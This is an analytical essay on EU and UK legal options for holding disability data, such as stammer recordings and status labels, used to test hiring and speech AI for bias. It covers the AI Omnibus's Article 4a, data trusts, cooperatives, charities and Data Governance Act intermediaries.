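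The main practical argument for a holding body is that it could pool records from many employers, since few have enough applicants with a rare disability to detect a gap on their own. But condition (d) of Article 4a prevents employers from pooling individual records, so an employer cannot send its labelled scores to another employer, the vendor or a holding body. It can publish an average for each group if the groups are large enough that the average does not identify anyone. The employers that most need pooling have the smallest groups, so they are the least likely to be able to publish these averages.

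The same condition stops the vendor and the employer from sharing the data. The vendor can change the model but doesn't know who is applying, while the employer knows the applicants but usually can't change the model. Van Bekkum argued that the two should be required to cooperate. The AI Omnibus allows each of them to use the data but still does not let them share it.

Van Bekkum concluded that the old exception did not allow providers to create "entire data sharing platforms". Article 4a keeps the same wording on access, so his conclusion still holds. It is less certain how strictly to read "other parties" in Article 4a. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes a controller's data processors, but "other parties" could include them. On the strict reading, even a cloud company that stores the data for an employer would be a problem. A more lenient reading would allow contractors who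 work only on the employer's instructions, but not an independent body that decides for itself who may use the data.

Data might still flow in the other direction. Van Bekkum suggests that a trusted third party that already holds sensitive data could perhaps pass it to a provider, so that the provider need not collect it from people directly. His example is a national statistics office supplying anonymised data. A provider needs no Article 9 exception for truly anonymous data, so the example doesn't settle whether a holding body could supply identifiable recordings. If it did, a regulator might object that the body, as another party, still had access to them. The more sensible reading is that condition (d) restricts what the provider does with its copy, but the text is not explicit.

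The deletion rule in condition (e) is just as hard to reconcile with a lasting collection. A vendor that tests its interview software, fixes a problem and deletes the recordings cannot use them to check next year's version. It is also hard to tell when a bias has been corrected for good, since a software update can bring it back. Van Bekkum accepts that a provider may keep synthetic or anonymised data made from the originals, but the European Disability Forum warns that synthetic data can reproduce the gaps and biases of the data used to create it.

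A collection like the Speech Accessibility Project, which many developers use over several years, would therefore need a different legal ground in the EU. Consent is the obvious ground for sample data, and the research exception is an alternative if a university runs the collection. Finding a ground for status labels is harder, but a holding body could ask applicants for them directly, since it has no power over their job prospects, or a member state could pass a specific law. A provider or deployer could still rely on Article 4a for its own short-term use of data from the collection, if regulators accept the narrower reading of condition (d). The provider or deployer could also avoid the problem by letting the holding body run the test and never receiving the data.

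### The dispute over the wider permission

The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents organisations of people with disabilities across Europe, opposed the change. It wants AI developers to find and correct bias, but objects in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that Article 4a lets them use disability data for this without asking for consent. Companies and public bodies mostly decide for themselves when they need the data and whether they have kept to the limits. EDF says that industry was the main force behind the change and that civil society had not asked for it.

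EDF also fears "unpaid data extraction", in which people with disabilities supply data and bear the risks while others own and profit from the product. This data can include a person's face, movements and signing style for sign language systems, and the voices of people with atypical speech for speech recognition.

How far Article 4a allows this depends on what "correction" means, which neither the Act nor its preamble defines. A vendor that compares error rates for 50 people is using their data to detect bias, but one that trains its model on hundreds of hours of their speech could say it is correcting bias. In the experiment by Moure and colleagues, such training halved one model's error rate on dysarthric speech. But even if the vendor deletes the recordings afterwards, it keeps the improved model. EDF's objection is therefore much stronger against correction than against detection, and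 regulators could answer part of it by reading "correction" narrowly.

Other organisations shared EDF's concern. According to EDF, Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions, warned in a joint statement on the Omnibus proposals that the approach risks making large-scale collection of sensitive data normal. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2026), the Dutch human rights institute, sent the statement to members of the Dutch Senate before a meeting on the proposals in March 2026. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked legislators to exclude children's data explicitly. The final Article 4a contains no such exclusion, so a company testing educational software may be able to use data about pupils' disabilities.

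In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, also objected to the safeguards. They argued that pseudonymisation is weak protection for detailed personal records, and cited research showing that advanced AI tools can identify the people in such records. They also noted that systems outside the high-risk category escape most of the AI Act's other requirements, which makes it harder for regulators to notice misuse.

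The best argument for the wider permission is that the list of high-risk systems leaves out many systems that can discriminate. Van Bekkum describes how the same Dutch human rights institute told Breeze, a Dutch dating app, in 2023 to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. A dating app is not a high-risk system, so the old exception did not let the company use the sensitive data it needed to find and fix the bias. EU legislators add in the preamble to the AI Omnibus that tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can shut some groups out of public services, even when the Act does not class them as high-risk.

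Data protection authorities accepted much of this argument. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) responds to the Commission's proposal on behalf of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies supported the extension in principle, reasoning that a biased system can harm more people after its release than a test exposes beforehand. But they asked for firmer limits, and legislators adopted several of them.

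The Commission had proposed to let organisations use sensitive data when "necessary", but the final text restores "strictly necessary". The authorities also asked legislators to limit the permission to biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, as Article 4a now does. They wanted examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such data, and the preamble gives the one about permits and licences. They also asked legislators to limit the permission for lower-risk systems to "sufficiently serious" harms, but the final text does not use those words. They had warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether deployers would have a duty to test. Legislators stated that deployers have no such duty, so deployers cannot cite a legal obligation as their basis under Article 6.

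EDF is right that people lose some control, but they can still object when an employer relies on its legitimate interest, and the employer then needs compelling reasons to continue. They have no such right when a vendor acts under a legal obligation. Requiring consent would not solve the problem when employers do the testing, because an applicant's consent to an employer is rarely valid, and a strict consent rule would stop employers from testing their own decisions.

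A holding body could narrow the disagreement, because people can refuse to give it their data without risking a job. It might also limit what companies can do under Article 4a. If a vendor can test its software on recordings that people chose to give the body, the vendor will find it harder to argue that using applicants' data without consent is strictly necessary. This limit would apply only if the body had enough suitable data and a court accepted that borrowing it was a realistic alternative.

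### What the Data Omnibus would change

The Data Omnibus, a separate Commission proposal of November 2025, would amend the GDPR and change the rules on data intermediaries. It is still under negotiation. According to EDRi, it would add exceptions to Article 9 for AI development, including cases where a developer finds it impossible or disproportionately difficult to remove sensitive data from a dataset. For example, a company that trains a speech model on a million hours of audio will inevitably include recordings of people who stammer, and it would not have to find and delete them all.

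This exception would do little for a holding body, because it concerns sensitive data that a developer has failed to remove, whereas the body collects such data deliberately and must know which recordings come from people who stammer. The exception also would not help the speech company find out how well its model works for those people, since nobody has labelled their voices. It could, however, make developers less willing to pay for recordings that people gave with consent, if they can lawfully keep similar ones gathered without asking.

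EDRi also fears that the proposal will narrow what counts as personal data. That change could matter more to a holding body than the new exceptions. If the final law treated coded records as non-personal in the hands of someone who cannot trace the codes back to people, a tester who received coded disability labels from the body might not need an Article 9 exception. Testing would become easier, but the people the labels describe would lose their GDPR rights against the tester and would have to rely mainly on the body's contract with the tester.

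## Data trusts, cooperatives and what a trustee owes people

Someone who gives a recording of her stammer to an organisation that holds data has her GDPR rights and whatever the organisation promised her by contract. Neither requires the people who run the organisation to put her interests before their own. Trust law, in England and the countries that inherited it, imposes that duty on trustees.

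### What a trustee owes

*Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), from a working group convened by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, traces trusts to medieval England. Landowners who went on crusade transferred their estates to caretakers, and some came home to a dispute over who owned the land. The ordinary courts could not help them because the caretaker was now the legal owner, but the Court of Chancery, which decided cases by what was fair, upheld their claims.

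A settlor puts an asset into a trust, and a trustee must manage it for the benefit of the beneficiaries. One person can be both settlor and beneficiary. For a trust to exist, the settlor must clearly intend to create one, define what it contains, and identify the beneficiaries by name or by a description such as "adults in Scotland who stammer".

A trustee has a fiduciary duty, which means they must be loyal to the beneficiaries alone. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), contrast this with the ordinary duty of care, under which a company only has to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. A company could meet that standard by storing recordings securely and still profit from them. A trustee may charge for the work but may not otherwise profit from the trust, or let personal interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. If a beneficiary sues, the trustee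 has to prove that the trust was managed loyally, prudently and impartially, whereas claimants normally have to prove fault.

Some scholars would place such duties on the companies that collect data. The American law professor Jack Balkin suggested tax incentives for companies that agree to act as "information fiduciaries" with limited obligations. The legal scholar Delacroix and the machine learning researcher Lawrence object that a company must also make money for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who owns shares in the firm that makes the drugs she prescribes. By the same reasoning, a vendor of interview software could not be a trustee for the applicants it scores. Trust law therefore already provides much of the separation from commerce that Binns and Kirkham wanted.

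### The bottom-up data trust

Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people pool their data rights in a trust of their choice. The GDPR lets a person ask a company for a copy of her data, move some of it elsewhere and, in some cases, have it erased. Few people use these rights, and a company loses little when one person does. A trustee acting for ten thousand people could bargain over how the company uses their data by threatening to withdraw all of it.

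One proposal is to have many data trusts with different terms. The trustees of one might release data freely for medical research, while those of another might take as few risks as possible, and people could move between trusts. The trustees would not have to store the data, which could stay with the hospital or company that collected it while the trustees negotiated who else might use it.

One of their examples is medical research. Researchers often ask for a patient's consent when she is about to learn that she may be seriously ill, and it is hard to think carefully about data then. If she had joined a trust earlier, she would have considered her preferences calmly. Similarly, a job applicant who stammers could decide how widely to share that fact before an employer was waiting for her answer.

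*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI, uses a similar definition. People pool their data or data rights to negotiate terms of use together, independent trustees with fiduciary duties oversee this, and legal and technical safeguards protect against misuse. Of the 45 practitioners and experts the researchers surveyed, 82% agreed with the definition, but one objected that it does not say to whom the trustees owe their duty. That is a serious gap, because trustees who also owed loyalty to software companies could justify almost any use of the data.

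### A request to test interview software

Suppose 300 people who stammer have recorded answers to mock interview questions and set up a trust to control the recordings. The trust's founding document, called the trust deed, lets the trustees approve uses that help speech technology work better for people who stammer. A vendor asks to test its interview-scoring system on the recordings.

The vendor is a more likely applicant than an employer, because it can change the system. It tells the trustees what it wants to measure, who will handle the recordings, whether it also wants to train its model on them, and when it will delete its copies. The trustees first check the request against the deed. If the deed allowed only tests of dictation software, they would have to refuse, even if they thought the test was a good idea.

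Next, the trustees check what each person agreed to. Delacroix and Lawrence expect trustees to negotiate consent collectively, but under the GDPR they can allow only uses that each person has consented to, though they may allow fewer. They must therefore leave out the recordings of anyone who did not agree to tests of hiring software.

The trustees would find it harder to decide whether the test is in the beneficiaries' interests. Before any employer uses the system, the test might reveal that it marks down people who stammer. But someone at the vendor might recognise a voice, and the vendor might advertise a good result as proof that its product is fair. Some beneficiaries will think that no machine should score interviews. The trustees must also be impartial between beneficiaries, so they could insist on separate results for mild and severe stammers. They could require the vendor to publish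 those results, good or bad, and forbid it to train on the recordings.

The vendor may offer a fee. The trustees can accept it for the trust but must not let it determine their decision, which is difficult if such fees pay their salaries. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a trust that has to earn its income from data may start to prioritise its financial performance.

Beneficiaries of an English trust do not normally vote on their trustees' decisions. A deed can give them a vote or require the trustees to consult them continually, and Delacroix and Lawrence note that such a trust would work much like a cooperative, but with stricter duties for those in charge. Without such terms, a person who objects can veto only the use of her own recording. She can withdraw her consent and usually have the recording erased. If the trustees relied on the GDPR's research rules instead of consent, however,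 researchers could keep the recording when erasing it would seriously impair their work. Trustees who want people to have a real veto should therefore rely on consent.

If the vendor breaks the terms, such as by training its next model on the recordings, the trustees can sue it for breach of contract, so no volunteer has to bring that case alone. Each volunteer can still complain to the data protection authority. If a trustee approved the request while working for the vendor as a consultant, any beneficiary could take him to court, and the court could remove him and make him give up what he earned.

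However, a court cannot undo the copying of a recording, and beneficiaries may never find out that it was copied. The Ada Lovelace Institute's working group asks how beneficiaries would recognise a trustee's bad judgement in a complicated data deal. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that strict duties may make little difference if the trustee cannot afford to compensate people. They ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance, and who would pay for it.

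### The same request to a cooperative, a charity or a company

The members of a cooperative own it, and usually each has one vote. They could vote on the vendor's request themselves or elect a board to decide. Voting gives people more control than an ordinary trust does, but it favours the majority. Members with mild stammers could approve a test that reports only an average, while trustees would have to consider everyone.

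Members can also set rules in advance. Salus Coop, a health data cooperative founded in Barcelona in 2017, worked with members of the public to write a licence for the data its members donate. The licence covers only health and social research by bodies such as universities, and it requires anonymised data and free access to the results. A university might be able to study interview software under such a licence, but the software's vendor could not use the data to test it. Some members would want that restriction, though it excludes the company best placed to fix the system. The anonymisation requirement would also be hard to meet for voice recordings.

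Cooperatives depend on people joining and taking part. The Good Data, a British cooperative, sold its members' anonymised browsing data and used the profits for its running costs and social lending in developing countries. It asked to close in 2019, after it failed to attract enough members and Google rejected its software from the Chrome Web Store. Members can also lose control of a cooperative. In 2020 the board of Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian retailer with five million members, sold the business to an American private equity firm, saying the only alternative was liquidation. If a data cooperative sold itself this way, the buyer might get the recordings. British law offers some protection through the community interest company, whose rules can include a lock on its assets.

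A charity's trustees have a duty to pursue its purposes. A charity for people who stammer could approve the vendor's test over the objections of many volunteers if its trustees reasonably believed that the test would help people who stammer in general. An objector would normally have to rely on her GDPR rights, the charity's promises to her, or a complaint to the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's working group doubts that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, is equipped to oversee a data platform. Still, donors and researchers understand the charitable form, and UK Biobank, a charity, runs one of the world's best-known collections of volunteers' health data.

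A plain contract is the cheapest option. Each volunteer makes an agreement with the holding body, which makes another with the vendor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's working group thinks that contracts with audits can work for simple exchanges, but they give people only the protections written into them. If volunteers agreed to "testing speech technology", the body could approve the interview test without asking whether they had job interviews in mind. Each party must also enforce its own agreement, and someone who gave ten minutes of speech is unlikely to sue a software company.

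If the body needs staff and has to last, its founders could set up a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. Its directors owe loyalty to the company, so the working group suggests adding an independent guarantor to check that the board keeps to the rules.

For sample data with one narrow purpose, a well-written contract and the GDPR give volunteers most of the protection a trust would. A trustee's loyalty matters more when the rules leave the decision open, or when the data could do serious harm. The clearest case is a list of which job applicants have a disability.

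### Whether data and data rights can go into a trust

The person who creates a trust, the settlor, must put property into it, and lawyers disagree about whether data counts as property. *Data trusts* (2019) is a legal report that Queen Mary University of London and two law firms wrote for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. It rejected the use of trust law and concluded that data "is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense". Earlier cases support this conclusion. In 1978, for example, an English court held that the confidential information in an exam paper was not property that a student could steal.

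Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trustee holds rights, whatever those rights concern. A solicitor who keeps clients' money in a bank account holds a claim against the bank in trust for them. In a dispute between the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren, English judges accepted a trust over contracts that nobody could assign. What a data trust can hold then depends on which rights people have over their data, and the GDPR settles much of that. Ben McFarlane, a professor of property law at Oxford, made a similar argument, as did a paper from the National University of Singapore.

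A sound recording is easier to put in a trust than a disability label is. UK law gives copyright in a recording to whoever arranges for it to be made, and trustees already hold intellectual property. A table entry identifying someone as having a stammer has no copyright of its own, so the trustee would have to rely on the person's data protection rights.

It is less clear whether people can hand over those rights. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that, under the GDPR as it stood in 2019, people could not mandate a third party to use their rights of access, portability and erasure unless legislators changed the law. Article 80 lets people mandate certain non-profit bodies to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but it does not mention access, portability or erasure. The body must also be active in data protection, so a group that supports people who stammer might not qualify. According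 to the Ada Lovelace Institute's working group, experts disagree about how far the GDPR allows delegation. Solicitors in the UK already make access requests for clients, but they act on each client's instructions, whereas a data trustee would need a lasting power to decide.

McFarlane has suggested a way round the problem, in which the person keeps her GDPR right but declares that she holds it in trust for the data trustee, who must use its benefit according to the terms of the data trust. The Commission's 2020 draft of the Data Governance Act stated that people could not confer or delegate their data rights to a data cooperative. The working group thought that McFarlane's workaround would survive such a rule. For it to work, a court would still have to accept that the trustee could direct how someone uses a personal right.

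This dispute matters little for sample data, which volunteers give directly to the body, but it matters much more for checking real decisions. A trustee who could request the interview scores of 200 rejected applicants who stammer could start to build a discrimination case, but would also need scores from applicants who do not stammer. The right of access covers scores, but the employer has up to a month to reply and can choose the format. The right to portability requires a machine-readable format but covers only data that the person provided, so it would probably cover the recording but not the score.

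Employers may not cooperate. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study of access requests in which a substantial proportion of organisations broke the law, and some large ones said they had never received a request. The researchers who ran it argued that people would get further by making requests collectively.

### Countries without trust law

Most EU countries have civil-law systems, which did not develop the trust. German law restricts ownership to physical objects. Ireland and Cyprus inherited English trust law, so a body holding the data could set up there, and courts in civil-law countries sometimes recognise foreign trusts. A comparison of 11 legal systems commissioned by GPAI found that even countries with a common-law heritage, such as Kenya and South Africa, use trusts less widely than England does.

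Some civil-law systems have equivalents. Quebec's civil code has its own form of trust, which would let an administrator manage pooled data rights. The structure of Germany's savings banks, the Sparkassen, obliges them to act in their customers' interests. A holding body there could write a duty of loyalty into its statutes or contracts. EU law separately requires registered data intermediaries to act in people's best interests.

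A court's power to supervise trustees is harder to copy in a contract. Delacroix and Lawrence stress that English judges can intervene for the beneficiaries and can judge a trustee's conduct by standards of good faith that nobody wrote down in advance. A contract can shift the burden of proof to the body, but it cannot give a court that general power.

### What the pilots set up

The ODI defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". With UK government money, it ran three pilots that ended on 31 March 2019, about three months after their launch. According to Pinsent Masons, one of the two law firms involved, one pilot explored sharing video and audio from the wild to reduce the illegal wildlife trade, another concerned food waste, and the third looked at data on energy use, parking spaces and electric vehicle charging in the London borough of Greenwich.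 None dealt with health or disability, and much of the data was not about individuals, so the pilots could show little about what a trustee owes the people in a dataset.

The ODI reported great demand for data trusts, although its lawyers had advised against using trust law to create them. Pinsent Masons has since explained that a data trust can be a separate company or an agreement between several parties. Neither form automatically creates a duty of loyalty to the people whose data it covers.

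A 2017 review for the UK government recommended data trusts to help organisations share data for AI. It defined these as a repeatable set of terms and mechanisms, and Delacroix and Lawrence criticised this use of the word "trust" as marketing. Wendy Hall, who co-wrote the review, later chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute's working group. She acknowledged in the group's report that calling something a trust does not make it trustworthy, and cited Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate that proposed a "civic data trust" in 2019 for data from sensors and cameras in a redeveloped part of Toronto. The company abandoned the whole development in 2020 after strong local opposition, blaming economic uncertainty.

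The label "trust" can be especially harmful with disability data. Someone who hides a stammer from employers might disclose it to a "trust" because she assumes its managers must be loyal to her. If the "trust" is an agreement between software companies, she has risked exposure for a protection she does not have.

The Data Trusts Initiative (2021) used Delacroix and Lawrence's stricter meaning of "data trust" in its response to the EU's consultation on data governance, and it announced three pilots in 2022. Gardner (2022) reports that the one in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, would ask residents how data could help with matters such as health and the environment. The other two were about health. According to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023), one was a General Practice Data Trust, and the other was attached to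 Born in Scotland, a pilot study of pregnant women and their children.

Born in Scotland is the closest of these to a trust for disability data, because it involves sensitive records that researchers want to use for years. The University of Edinburgh's *Born in Scotland Data Trust* describes a plan to look after health, administrative and social data and to give participants, including young people, a say in how researchers use it. The University of Warwick, a partner in the project, contrasted the model with the usual arrangement for health research, in which a university, hospital or charity is in charge. The published outputs it lists (a blog, an animation from July 2023 and an infographic) explain how a data trust might work for such a study but do not describe trustees making decisions about anyone's records.

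The GPAI survey found the same gap more widely. No participating project performed all the functions of a data trust through one organisation. Respondents gave MIDATA, through which people contribute personal data to medical research, and Swash, which pools and sells browsing data, as examples of data trusts, but neither appeared to have independent trustees with fiduciary duties. Nearly three quarters of respondents worked in Europe, so the survey may have missed working trusts elsewhere. Some respondents doubted that any project could combine fiduciary duties with all the safeguards in the definition.

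## Registered intermediaries in EU data-governance law

Binns and Kirkham wanted the body holding the data to register with a public authority and accept its monitoring. A trust deed cannot set up a public register or give an authority power over the organisations on it. The EU's Data Governance Act provides for both, and it regulates two kinds of organisation that a disability body might become. A data intermediation service connects people or firms that hold data with others who want to use it. A data altruism organisation is a non-profit that collects data people give voluntarily for purposes of general interest.

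The European Commission proposed the Act in November 2020. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a compromise text a year later, and the Council of the EU (2021) prepared to endorse it. Parliament approved its version of the proposal on 6 April 2022, and the Act became law as Regulation (EU) 2022/868 of 30 May. Member states had until 24 September 2023 to name the authorities that would supervise these organisations.

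Legislators dropped the draft's ban on delegating data rights to a cooperative, which bears on the argument over data trusts. In the final preamble, they wrote only that GDPR rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. They also expected some services to help people use those rights, for instance to see their data, have it erased or withdraw consent. A volunteer could therefore ask such a service to send an access request for her. It remains uncertain whether a trustee could decide for her when to send one.

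Registration does not give an organisation any new right to use disability data. The Data Governance Act creates no legal basis for processing personal data, and the GDPR prevails wherever the two conflict. A registered organisation holding the data would still need each volunteer's explicit consent or another exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

### What a data intermediation service must do

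Under the Act, a data intermediation service is one that aims to establish commercial relationships for data sharing between an undetermined number of people or organisations with data and those who want to use it. The examples in the preamble are mostly about business, such as marketplaces where companies offer data to others and pools whose contributors earn a reward when someone licenses the data. But Article 10 also covers data cooperatives and services that connect individuals with data users.

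A start-up might plan a website where anyone who stammers can offer recordings and any speech technology company can pay to use them. Before opening, it must notify the authority in the member state where it has its head office, stating who owns it and what service it plans to offer. It does not have to wait for approval, because legislators chose not to require a licence. One notification covers the whole EU.

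A start-up that acts as a data intermediary can ask its national authority to confirm that it follows the rules. It may use an official logo and call itself "recognised in the Union" only after the authority confirms this. The Commission's public register lists every provider that has notified an authority, so volunteers cannot take a listing as proof that the start-up has been checked.

Article 12 contains the main rules. The start-up may use the recordings only to make them available to data users, so it could not train its own speech model on them. It must keep a log of its activity and offer fair, non-discriminatory access to both volunteers and companies. It cannot give a company a better price for also buying its other services. If it becomes insolvent, people must still be able to exercise their rights over their recordings.

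The provider must also run the service through a separate legal person. That is less than Binns and Kirkham asked for, because a subsidiary is a separate legal person. A vendor of interview software could own all the shares in the company that runs the service and appoint its directors. The subsidiary could not favour its parent over other customers, but few people would call it independent of commerce.

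The Act comes closest to trust law in requiring services for individuals to act in their best interest, and its preamble uses the word "fiduciary". Under Article 12, however, this duty applies only where the service helps people exercise their rights, in particular by explaining what a company intends to do with their data before they consent, whereas an English trustee must be loyal in every decision about the trust. The Act also leaves compensation to the service's contracts and to national law. A volunteer whose recording reached someone who should not have it would therefore have no claim under the Act itself, and the burden of proof would not shift to the service as it does to a trustee.

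The authority can demand information, impose fines, suspend a service or close it down. Anyone can complain to it, alone or as a group, and so could a disabled people's organisation. If the authority does nothing, the people affected can go to a court or an impartial review body.

Binns and Kirkham did not name a supervisor. The Act lets each member state choose one. It can be the state's data protection authority, and any other body must consult that authority on GDPR questions where relevant. The Act requires the supervisor to have expertise in data sharing but not in disability or discrimination. A supervisor with only the required expertise would probably notice a service that sold recordings to advertisers, but would be less likely to notice one that let a vendor publish a single flattering average for everyone who stammers.

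### What a data altruism organisation must do

Data altruism is the Act's term for sharing data voluntarily, with consent, and with no reward beyond compensation for the costs of taking part. The sharing must serve a purpose of general interest, such as healthcare, better public services or scientific research.

An organisation does not need to register to collect data in this way. If it wants to call itself a recognised data altruism organisation, it has to meet the conditions in Article 18:

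- it carries out data altruism activities;
- it is a legal person set up under national law to meet objectives of general interest;
- it operates on a not-for-profit basis and is legally independent of any entity that operates for profit;
- it keeps its data altruism work functionally separate from its other activities;
- it follows a rulebook that the Commission was to write, covering such things as security and the information volunteers receive.

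Functional separation means a separate structure for the work, which can stay inside the same organisation.

The authority evaluates each application and has 12 weeks to register an organisation that qualifies. This is closer to what Binns and Kirkham had in mind than the notification for commercial services, because the authority checks every organisation before registering it. The organisation must submit its statutes, its sources of income and the kinds of personal data it plans to handle. It must also publish its sources of income on its website, so people who stammer could find out before recording anything whether a speech company pays for the collection.

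Once registered, the organisation must tell people what their data is for before anyone processes it. It may not use the data for other objectives, and it must make consent easy to withdraw. It must record everyone it has allowed to process the data, with the date, the declared purpose and any fee. Every year it must send the authority a report that lists these users, summarises any results, and accounts for its revenue and spending.

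If a vendor tested its interview software on the recordings, the authority would learn from the yearly report the vendor's name, what it paid and, in summary, what the test found. But the Act does not require anyone to publish the report, so volunteers who want to read the results would need the organisation to promise them access.

The Act also calls for an easy-to-understand European consent form that organisations can adapt to their sector, available on paper and in machine-readable form. Such a form could have saved a small organisation a lot of work when seeking consent from people with very different disabilities in several countries.

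The rules for altruism organisations contain no duty to act in volunteers' best interest. Like a charity, the organisation serves a purpose. If it thinks a test would help people who stammer in general, the Act does not require it to consider whether the test is good for the 300 people whose voice recordings it holds, beyond keeping to what they agreed to. Founders who want trustee-like loyalty have to write it into the organisation's statutes. The sanctions are also milder. The authority can order the organisation to stop a breach and, if it does not, remove its label and registration.

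### Which category fits a disability body

A charity might collect recordings from people who stammer and let vendors test software on the recordings. Article 10 of the Data Governance Act would cover the charity only if it aimed to establish commercial relationships, a term the Act does not define. The charity could still be covered if it charged nothing, because data sharing under the Act can be free of charge.

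Article 15 exempts non-profits from the intermediation rules insofar as they collect altruistically given data for objectives of general interest, unless they aim to establish commercial relationships between an undetermined number of data suppliers and users. If the vendor deals only with the charity, and the charity keeps the fee to cover its costs, the volunteers have no commercial relationship with the vendor and the exemption should hold. If the charity introduced volunteers to vendors and passed the payments on, it would probably have to notify as an intermediary.

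The altruism category also suits independent testing better. A holding body might want to run eight vendors' products on the same recordings and publish the error rates. If that body were an intermediary, a regulator could object that it was using the data itself, because an intermediary may only put data at the disposal of users. The preamble envisages "personal data spaces", in which processing takes place without the data going to anyone else, so a vendor could perhaps run its own test inside the intermediary's system. An altruism organisation, according to the preamble, can process data for purposes it sets itself or let others do so.

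It can also refuse vendors more easily. An intermediary that owes all data users non-discriminatory access would need a defensible reason to refuse a company with a poor record, though it could always cite the limits of what volunteers had agreed to.

Some forms of organisation cannot meet Article 18. A data trust in the English sense has no legal personality, so it could not register itself, but a non-profit company acting as its trustee could apply. A cooperative that shares its income among members would fail the not-for-profit condition. A foundation controlled by a speech company would fail the independence condition, but one that only receives donations from the company might meet it.

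A disabled people's organisation that also arranges home care could qualify as a registered intermediary by setting up a separate unit for the data. This would reduce the pressure clients may feel to share their data, but only if care staff cannot see who refused.

Under the altruism category, nobody may pay volunteers for their time. The organisation can refund a taxi fare to the recording studio, but it cannot pay a fee for three hours of reading sentences aloud unless a regulator accepts lost earnings as a cost. It may still charge the vendor for access. The European Disability Forum's complaint about unpaid data extraction therefore also applies to an officially recognised non-profit if the vendor then sells a better product. Volunteers who want payment would need a cooperative or a commercial intermediary, which the Act regulates under the other set of rules.

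Testing whether hiring software fails disabled people may well count as an objective of "general interest". It is not among the Act's examples, but the list is open and includes scientific research and public policy-making. National law may define the term, so the answer could vary between countries. Improving a commercial product is harder to defend on this ground than testing one, although the preamble mentions machine learning among the intended uses. A cautious body could register for testing alone and leave training out of its stated objectives.

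Disability status labels fit the Act's categories far less well. For repeated discrimination audits, a body would need employers' scores and a record of which applicants have a disability. Twelve employers that agree by contract to pool this information may count as a closed group, which the Act excludes from its definition of intermediation. The altruism rules don't cover the arrangement either, because they let companies donate only non-personal data and an applicant's score is personal. Each applicant would have to consent to the use of her own score and disability status.

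That is possible in principle, since an altruism organisation may process data that others have collected. Member states may also adopt policies that help people donate the data public bodies have about them. An applicant could then let a benefits office confirm her disability to the holding body. But the holding body would still learn nothing about applicants who hide their disability, as with any audit that relies on consent.

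A public authority could hold the data instead. The Act's intermediation rules exclude public bodies' data sharing services that do not aim to establish commercial relationships. A separate chapter covers protected data that public bodies already hold, which could include a benefits office's disability records. The office need not release these records, but if it does, it can require anonymisation or let testers use them only inside a secure system it controls, and it may charge no more than the necessary costs. Exclusive deals are normally unlawful, and a justified one can last no more than 12 months, so a single vendor could not buy the records for itself. The vendor would still need a GDPR basis for any record that identified someone.

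### How many services have registered

The Commission runs the EU-wide registers. According to *Data Intermediation Services*, an explainer by the analytics company SealMetrics, 27 intermediaries had registered when the Commission proposed changing the rules, an average of one per member state. The Commission had expected 100 to 150. The figure is second-hand and excludes data altruism organisations. It also does not show whether any of the 27 work with disability data.

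Low registration means different things in the two categories. Providers of services covered by Article 10 must notify, so a count of 27 suggests that few such services exist, that some have not notified, or that companies have arranged their business to fall outside the definition. Registration is optional for data altruism, so a disability charity can collect recordings for years without registering, and a short register would not be evidence that such collections are rare.

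SealMetrics blames the burden of compulsory registration. The Commission gives a similar explanation in its proposal for the Data Omnibus. Its evaluation found weaknesses in the definition of an intermediary and rules so strict that providers struggled to finance themselves sustainably. The Commission considered the obligation to keep the service in a separate company the most critical of these rules.

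### What the Commission wants to change

The European Commission proposes to repeal the Data Governance Act and move what is left of these rules into the Data Act, the EU's law on access to and use of data. The main differences for a holding body would be as follows.

| | Data Governance Act, in force | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries: registration | Compulsory notification, no approval needed | Voluntary, with a decision within 12 weeks |
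| Intermediaries: separation from other business | Separate legal person | Functional separation, with extra conditions |
| Intermediaries: sanctions | Fines, suspension or closure | Order to comply, then loss of the label and removal from the register |
| Altruism organisations: conditions | Non-profit, independent of for-profit entities, functionally separate, follows the rulebook | The same, without the rulebook |
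| Altruism organisations: openness | Records of all users and a yearly report | No such duty |
| Consent | Standard European form | No standard form |

The label would become harder to get in one respect. Today an intermediary goes on the register as soon as it notifies, while under the proposal an authority would first have to decide that it meets the criteria. A service that did not want the label would have no duties under this law. The start-up with the website for people who stammer could skip registration and be bound only by the GDPR and its own contracts. Its volunteers would have to know that a missing logo meant the service had no duties under this law.

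Functional separation would let a company run a recognised intermediary as a department. An interview software vendor could have one team collecting recordings from people with speech impairments and another selling the software, under the same management. Under the Commission's conditions, prices could not depend on whether a customer bought additional services, and a company designated as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, could not use the arrangement to offer such services. The duty to act in people's best interest would remain, with the same narrow scope.

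If the proposal passes, altruism organisations will still have to be legally independent of for-profit entities, so the altruism register will be the only one of the two that guarantees anything close to the separation Binns and Kirkham asked for.

But those organisations would face much less of the scrutiny that makes the current register useful. The Commission considers the rulebook and the consent form unnecessary, partly because European data protection authorities are preparing guidance on personal data in research. It would also abolish the reporting duties, which might be a relief to a charity with two employees. The GDPR would still require the charity to keep a general record of its processing, and the authority could still request information if it had a reason to. But the authority would not routinely receive a list of the vendors that had used recordings of disabled people and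 how much they had paid.

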